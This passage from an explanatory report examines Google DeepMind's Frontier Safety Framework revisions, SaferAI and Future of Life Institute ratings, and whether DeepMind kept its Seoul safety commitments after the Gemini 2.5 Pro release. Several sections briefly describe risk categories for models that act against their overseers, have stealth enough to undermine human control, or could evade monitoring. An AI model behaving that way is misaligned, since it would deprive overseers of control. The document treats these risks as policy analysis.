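By version 3.0, DeepMind had added harmful manipulation as a risk and an exploratory section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the people in charge of it. It also said it would keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas. This partly addresses the criticism that DeepMind looked only at dangers it had already chosen.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes the search in a little more detail, saying that staff consider a wide range of risks using internal lists, their own expertise and outside research. DeepMind still does not commit to open-ended red teaming. It also treats any model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, so a model with a dangerous ability that nobody had listed would pass.

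#### Acceptance of risk

SaferAI had asked DeepMind to set a risk tolerance. Version 3.0 includes criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable, but they don't specify a probability or amount of harm. They roughly require that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to "an acceptable level". SaferAI kept DeepMind's score at 10% for stating a risk tolerance in words.

Several thresholds also became less precise. In version 2.0, one threshold for AI research described a rate of progress, for example twice that of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". DeepMind also merged two cybersecurity thresholds with numerical benchmarks into one without any.

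Version 3.0 also lets DeepMind conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another company has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for a single decision, since holding back a model does little good when attackers can use another. But it is dangerous as a general rule, because each company can point to its least careful rival, and standards can fall without anyone deciding to lower them.

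DeepMind kept this reasoning in version 3.1 but described its acceptance tests more fully. It also introduced two "Tracked Capability Levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that DeepMind cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control".

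The second of these partly addresses a criticism by Stelling and colleagues, who pointed out that version 3.0 gave no acceptance criteria for misalignment. DeepMind now promises periodic assessments of such models, including the risks of using them inside Google. But version 3.1 also moves the ability, previously an exploratory Critical Capability Level, to the less serious category and drops the higher level for models that could evade monitoring.

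DeepMind has also narrowed its 2024 plan to pause, or bring in additional protocols, when safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches a misuse threshold needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release outside Google, but not before further development. DeepMind requires adequate security for the model's weights in both cases.

#### Governance

Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph section on governance. DeepMind says it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. SaferAI had given it 0% for escalation procedures, so this is some progress. But DeepMind does not name any person, committee or council, or say who can overrule whom.

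The missing names matter more in this version because DeepMind's unnamed "governance function" can now allow a small, low-risk release to outside users without the usual test for dangerous capabilities, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

DeepMind also added a list of changes to version 3.1. Stelling and colleagues had complained that companies revise their frameworks without providing change logs or reasons, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has learned something or weakened a promise. The list partly addresses this by identifying what DeepMind added, but it doesn't give reasons or mention the higher misalignment level that disappeared.

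Google (2026) is more specific in a public report on its AI responsibility work, where it says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. So DeepMind does have an identifiable body for at least some of these decisions. SaferAI's method would give no credit for that unless DeepMind included it in the framework, where DeepMind could also say who sits on the forum and whether anyone can overrule it.

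## The ratings and the argument over DeepMind's Seoul commitments

DeepMind could have kept its Seoul commitments and still received a "weak" rating from SaferAI. SaferAI scored the quality of DeepMind's risk management against standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Google's promise in Seoul was narrower: to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to follow a set of practices, some only "as appropriate". SaferAI gave DeepMind 3% for risk tolerance largely because DeepMind had not quantified the risk it would accept, which the Seoul commitments do not require.

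SaferAI's second edition covered only the frameworks, so a company could also write an excellent one, break the pledge by ignoring it, and still score well.

A low rating can mean that a breach of the pledge would be hard to prove, but it is not evidence that one happened. Stelling and colleagues found the companies' frameworks so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. DeepMind now promises "regular" evaluations, for example, but it is unclear how long a gap between tests would break that promise.

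### Scorecards before and after the Seoul deadline

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published its *AI Safety Index 2024* on 11 December 2024, two months before the deadline. The index listed SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch among the most comprehensive related projects. Its evidence tables linked to TIME's article on the ratings in the entry on xAI's missing risk assessments, but not in any entry about DeepMind.

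The institute's panel gave DeepMind's framework a D-. Reviewers thought outsiders could not tell from DeepMind's or OpenAI's framework how well it would work, and that no company had properly specified when it would pause. The panel's evidence sheet has only "No relevant information" on how DeepMind would make sure its staff followed the framework. None of this was a breach, since the companies had until February. Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had signed the same pledge but had not yet published a framework, and the panel gave each of them an F.

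DeepMind met the deadline with version 2.0. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, then graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The announcement does not include a letter grade for Google or list it among the ten. The Midas Project credited Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and model autonomy, but described all the companies' risk thresholds as vague and incomplete, a complaint much like SaferAI's in October.

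However, DeepMind makes some of its safeguards depend on the rest of the industry adopting them too, and the Seoul text contains no such condition.

DeepMind did better than many signatories on publishing a framework. By November 2025, twenty companies had signed the commitments, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had still not published one. METR lists DeepMind among the twelve that had.

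The Future of Life Institute published its second index, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), on 17 July 2025, the same day as SaferAI's second ratings. The index took its grades for safety frameworks from SaferAI, as Hardin (2025) explained in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. Its D+ for DeepMind's framework is therefore not independent of SaferAI's assessment. DeepMind also fell behind OpenAI overall, partly because OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy and supplied information for the index.

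### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

A model release, not a rating, prompted the most serious accusation that DeepMind had broken the Seoul commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of the framework. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report.

On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published the report because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google wanted feedback from a limited release first and would publish its test results when the model went into full production. But TIME points out that Google had released the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people, days before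 that interview.

On 9 April, in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) linked the missing report to the Seoul commitments. They also cited two older pledges. At the White House in July 2023, Google had promised a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art, and that October it had accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, or its American counterpart had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro.

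Google published a model card, its usual summary of a model and its tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The card was eight pages long and had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. The document concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

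Outsiders waited 34 days for detailed results. Google said it had run its safety tests before the release, which would mean that only the publication was late.

### The lawmakers' letter and DeepMind's reply

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, from 60 British parliamentarians. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. It asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for future safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups test each model, and when.

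DeepMind rejected the accusation. A spokesperson said the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo safety checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. DeepMind told TIME that these other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the UK institute only after releasing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the outside groups with access to Gemini 1.5 Pro before its release had included a government body, which it thought was probably the UK institute.

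#### Was the report too late?

The critics' case is weakest on the delay in reporting. Companies agreed in Seoul to report publicly on their models and how they assess risk, but the commitments set no deadline after a release. The parliamentarians more or less conceded this by asking Google for a timetable. The White House pledge supports the critics better because it calls for a report on each major release.

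PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper for the letter, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of paragraph I, by publishing late and leaving external testing out of the first report. Paragraph I commits companies to assessing risks before deployment, which Google says it did, and to considering outside evaluations "as appropriate".

The UK institute's late access strengthens this charge, because a government tester that gets a model after the public does cannot influence the decision to release it. Still, Google did not promise in Seoul to give any particular government early access, and its home government is the US government.

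Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a poor defence. Google released the model outside the company on 25 March, which is deployment by Rohin Shah's definition.

#### Did Google explain who tested the model?

The critics' best argument rests on Paragraph VIII, and PauseAI calls Google's conduct an explicit violation of it. In that paragraph, companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risk. A company may therefore involve no outsiders, but it still has to say so. Google left the question of government testing unanswered from April until late August.

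Google seems to have fallen short of paragraph VIII for almost five months before supplying most of the missing information in a statement to a journalist. Google could reply that the paragraph does not mention individual models, so a general description of its work with outside testers would be enough. That reading is possible but would make the promise nearly useless to anyone who wants to know about a model already in public use.

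#### Were other companies worse?

Other AI companies also published safety reports that were late or thin, or published none. At the time of the letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) adds that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's.

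Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had also seen apparent violations elsewhere but chose Google because it was close by. DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This explains why British politicians wrote to Google rather than xAI, but it has no bearing on whether Google kept its own promises. Miller also wanted "real regulation" to replace company pledges. The British government had reportedly delayed its plans for an AI law.

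#### What SaferAI had to do with it

Neither the parliamentarians nor PauseAI cited SaferAI's ratings, and TIME and Fortune did not mention them in their coverage of the letter. The ratings are linked to the dispute indirectly, because Campos had brought up the Gemini 2.5 release in July when he explained DeepMind's low score. The dispute also shows why his complaint about the lack of solid commitments matters, since the two sides would have had much less to argue about if DeepMind's framework had included a date for publishing test results.

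### The weakened pledges of 2026

Google DeepMind (2026) cited the Seoul commitments again in April 2026, when it announced joint research with South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

Its grades from the Future of Life Institute had meanwhile improved, as the indexes from 2024 to 2026 show.

| Index | DeepMind overall (maximum 4.3) | DeepMind's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ (1.55) | D- |
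| July 2025 | C- (1.76) | D+ |
| December 2025 | C (2.08) | C+ |
| July 2026 | C (2.01) | C |

The rise is hard to interpret because the scoring changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, used evidence collected until 8 November, when version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework was in force. It gave DeepMind a C+ for its framework, while SaferAI gave version 3.0 only 20% overall. SaferAI reserves 100% for exemplary practice, so its percentages look harsher than letter grades. Neither scale defines a score at which a company passes or fails the Seoul pledge.

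The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, but seven outside reviewers did the scoring. They credited DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. They also repeated SaferAI's criticism of DeepMind's governance, because they could not tell which body inside the company could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

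Their main finding about the industry was that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer judged that DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns.

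The reviewer was right that DeepMind's commitments have weakened, since DeepMind no longer requires safeguards against misuse before further development. But "voided" seems too strong, because the 2024 framework never firmly promised to pause, and version 3.1 still requires those safeguards before a release.

This change does not clearly break the Seoul commitments either. Companies promised not to "develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. DeepMind could argue that a well-secured model inside the company stays below those thresholds. The UK government's text also lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain the change and give their reasons. DeepMind's list of changes in version 3.1 includes no reasons, so its critics have a better complaint about the missing explanation than about the change itself.

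The index also has an entry on the Seoul commitments, the closest thing to a judgement of DeepMind's compliance in 2026. The Future of Life Institute recorded that DeepMind had signed the pledge and published its framework, and that implementation was "in progress". It did not find a breach or revisit the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute. It recorded that Anthropic and Meta had "substantially implemented" theirs, though for Anthropic it relied on the company's own survey answers. DeepMind originally aimed to finish implementing its framework by early 2025. It has since added new risks and requirements, which may explain some of the delay.
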